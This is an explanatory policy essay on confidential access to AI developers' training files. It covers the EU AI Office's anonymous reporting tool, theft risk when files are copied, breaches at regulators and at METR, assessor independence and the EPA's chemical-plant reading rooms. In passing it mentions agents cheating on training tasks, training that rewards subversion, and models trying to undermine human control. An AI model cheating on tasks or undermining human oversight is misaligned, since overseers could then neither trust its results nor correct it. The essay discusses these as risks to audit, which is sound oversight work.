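In November 2025, the AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with developers. They can send documents anonymously and in any official EU language. The tool encrypts the reports, and the office can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent them. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report violations of the AI Act. It would protect an engineer in Paris against dismissal, but probably not one in San Francisco, where many of the people who train leading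 agents work.

The tool helps the AI Office learn what to ask for. A single message advising it to request the graders used in the third stage could be more useful than the 600 words in the Model Documentation Form.

### Whether the secrets are safe

Opponents of confidential disclosure point out that every new reader is another place from which someone can steal the files. Suppose each organisation that holds a full copy of the invented developer's training environments has an independent 5% chance per year of losing it to a thief. With only the developer's copy, the chance of a theft is 5%. If a regulator in Brussels, another in New York and an outside assessor each hold a copy as well, the chance that at least one of the four loses it is

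1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

or about 19%.

Hackers have stolen confidential information from regulators. In 2016, they broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and read companies' results before publication. Traders used those results to make at least $4 million. In December 2020, attackers broke into the European Medicines Agency's systems and took documents that companies had submitted about Covid-19 vaccines. Some of the documents appeared online the following month, and the agency found that the attackers had altered some of them before posting them.

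Attackers also target outside assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill on it. In May others systematically probed METR's systems, and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR handled confidential information from four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

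How much a thief would gain depends on the level of detail. The AI Office's files on training are mostly at levels 2 and 3. A thief would learn companies' plans and some of their reasoning, which a competitor would value, but wouldn't get a working set of environments. The objection is much stronger against a regulator that collected information at levels 4 and 5.

Such a regulator could leave the files where they are. An official or assessor who reads them on the developer's machines doesn't create another copy, so the chance of theft stays close to 5%. Both companies' arrangements work largely this way. But the developer could change the files after the visit, so the official can take away a hash, a short code computed from the files that comes out different if anybody alters them. If the agent later causes an accident, the official can ask for the files again and check whether they match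 the hash. Officials and assessors could still remember what they have read and take a better-paid job with a competitor.

### Whether assessors are independent

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff, too many personal ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

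Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR has less power than those examiners in one respect, because Anthropic can end its access, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners generally have to keep theirs confidential.

METR's record is some evidence that it doesn't simply defer to Anthropic. METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, because Anthropic had relied on a small internal survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests. Its November review also accepted that the risk was low but criticised how Anthropic had presented it. Neither review shows what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop training a model.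 Anthropic would then have the most reason to end METR's access, so METR would have the most reason to worry about losing it.

Not taking payment helps, but access is itself valuable to an organisation whose work depends on it. Assessors can also have other kinds of ties to developers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. A law could reduce these problems by giving assessors a right of access and letting a public body choose them, if there were enough competent organisations to choose from.

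### Whether the public can trust what it can't check

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the deeper objection that secrecy may keep the standards that auditing needs from ever appearing. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with settled rules, but the study of how people might lose control of AI has none. Companies don't make standard claims that an assessor could verify, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. An assessor's verdict is therefore largely a judgement. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't find mistakes in that judgement or use the evidence to develop better methods.

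Confidential access works best where this objection is weakest. "The agent could cheat on 30 of the 1,000 tasks we chose" is a count that a second assessor could repeat. "The risk from this agent is low" combines many such facts with opinions about how much each one matters. Apollo's four claims about OpenAI's models are in between. Whether training rewarded subversion is a more definite question than whether the models are safe, but assessors could still disagree about what counts as subversion.

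Adding a second assessor makes a verdict more trustworthy only if the two can make different mistakes. If each would miss a given fault 30% of the time, independently of the other, both would miss it only 9% of the time. But if the developer shows both the same files and introduces them to the same approved employees, they will probably miss the same things.

### The chemical plants' reading rooms

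The United States has tried a version of confidential access that was open to the public. Under the Clean Air Act, about 15,000 chemical plants, refineries and similar sites had to describe their worst possible accident to the Environmental Protection Agency, including how far a toxic cloud could travel and how many people lived within reach. The agency planned to put the scenarios online in 1999, but the FBI and the chemical industry warned that terrorists could search them for the deadliest targets. That August, Congress passed a law that kept the scenarios off the internet.

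The government then set up at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors had to show photo identification and could take notes but not make copies. Each could look up ten plants a month, plus any near where they lived or worked. Most other parts of the plants' safety plans stayed public, and companies had to explain their scenarios to local people, usually at a meeting.

The arrangement protected the complete list but let people learn about plants near them. Officials could still publish totals. In 2003, the Government Accountability Office reported that 123 plants each had a worst-case scenario that could threaten more than a million people.

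But one person reading about ten plants a month would have needed 125 years to cover them all. Journalists and researchers could no longer easily compare companies and embarrass the worst, one of the main ways public disclosure improves behaviour. Secrecy also didn't make the plants safer. Congress didn't create a general programme for securing high-risk chemical plants until 2006, and it let the programme lapse in 2023.

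A reading room for AI training could let customers and independent researchers examine the invented developer's 40,000 tasks without taking them away. This would protect the files fairly well, since nobody can memorise 40,000 folders of code. It would do much less to protect a level 3 explanation, because a visitor who read why partial credit had failed could remember the whole explanation after handing back the document.
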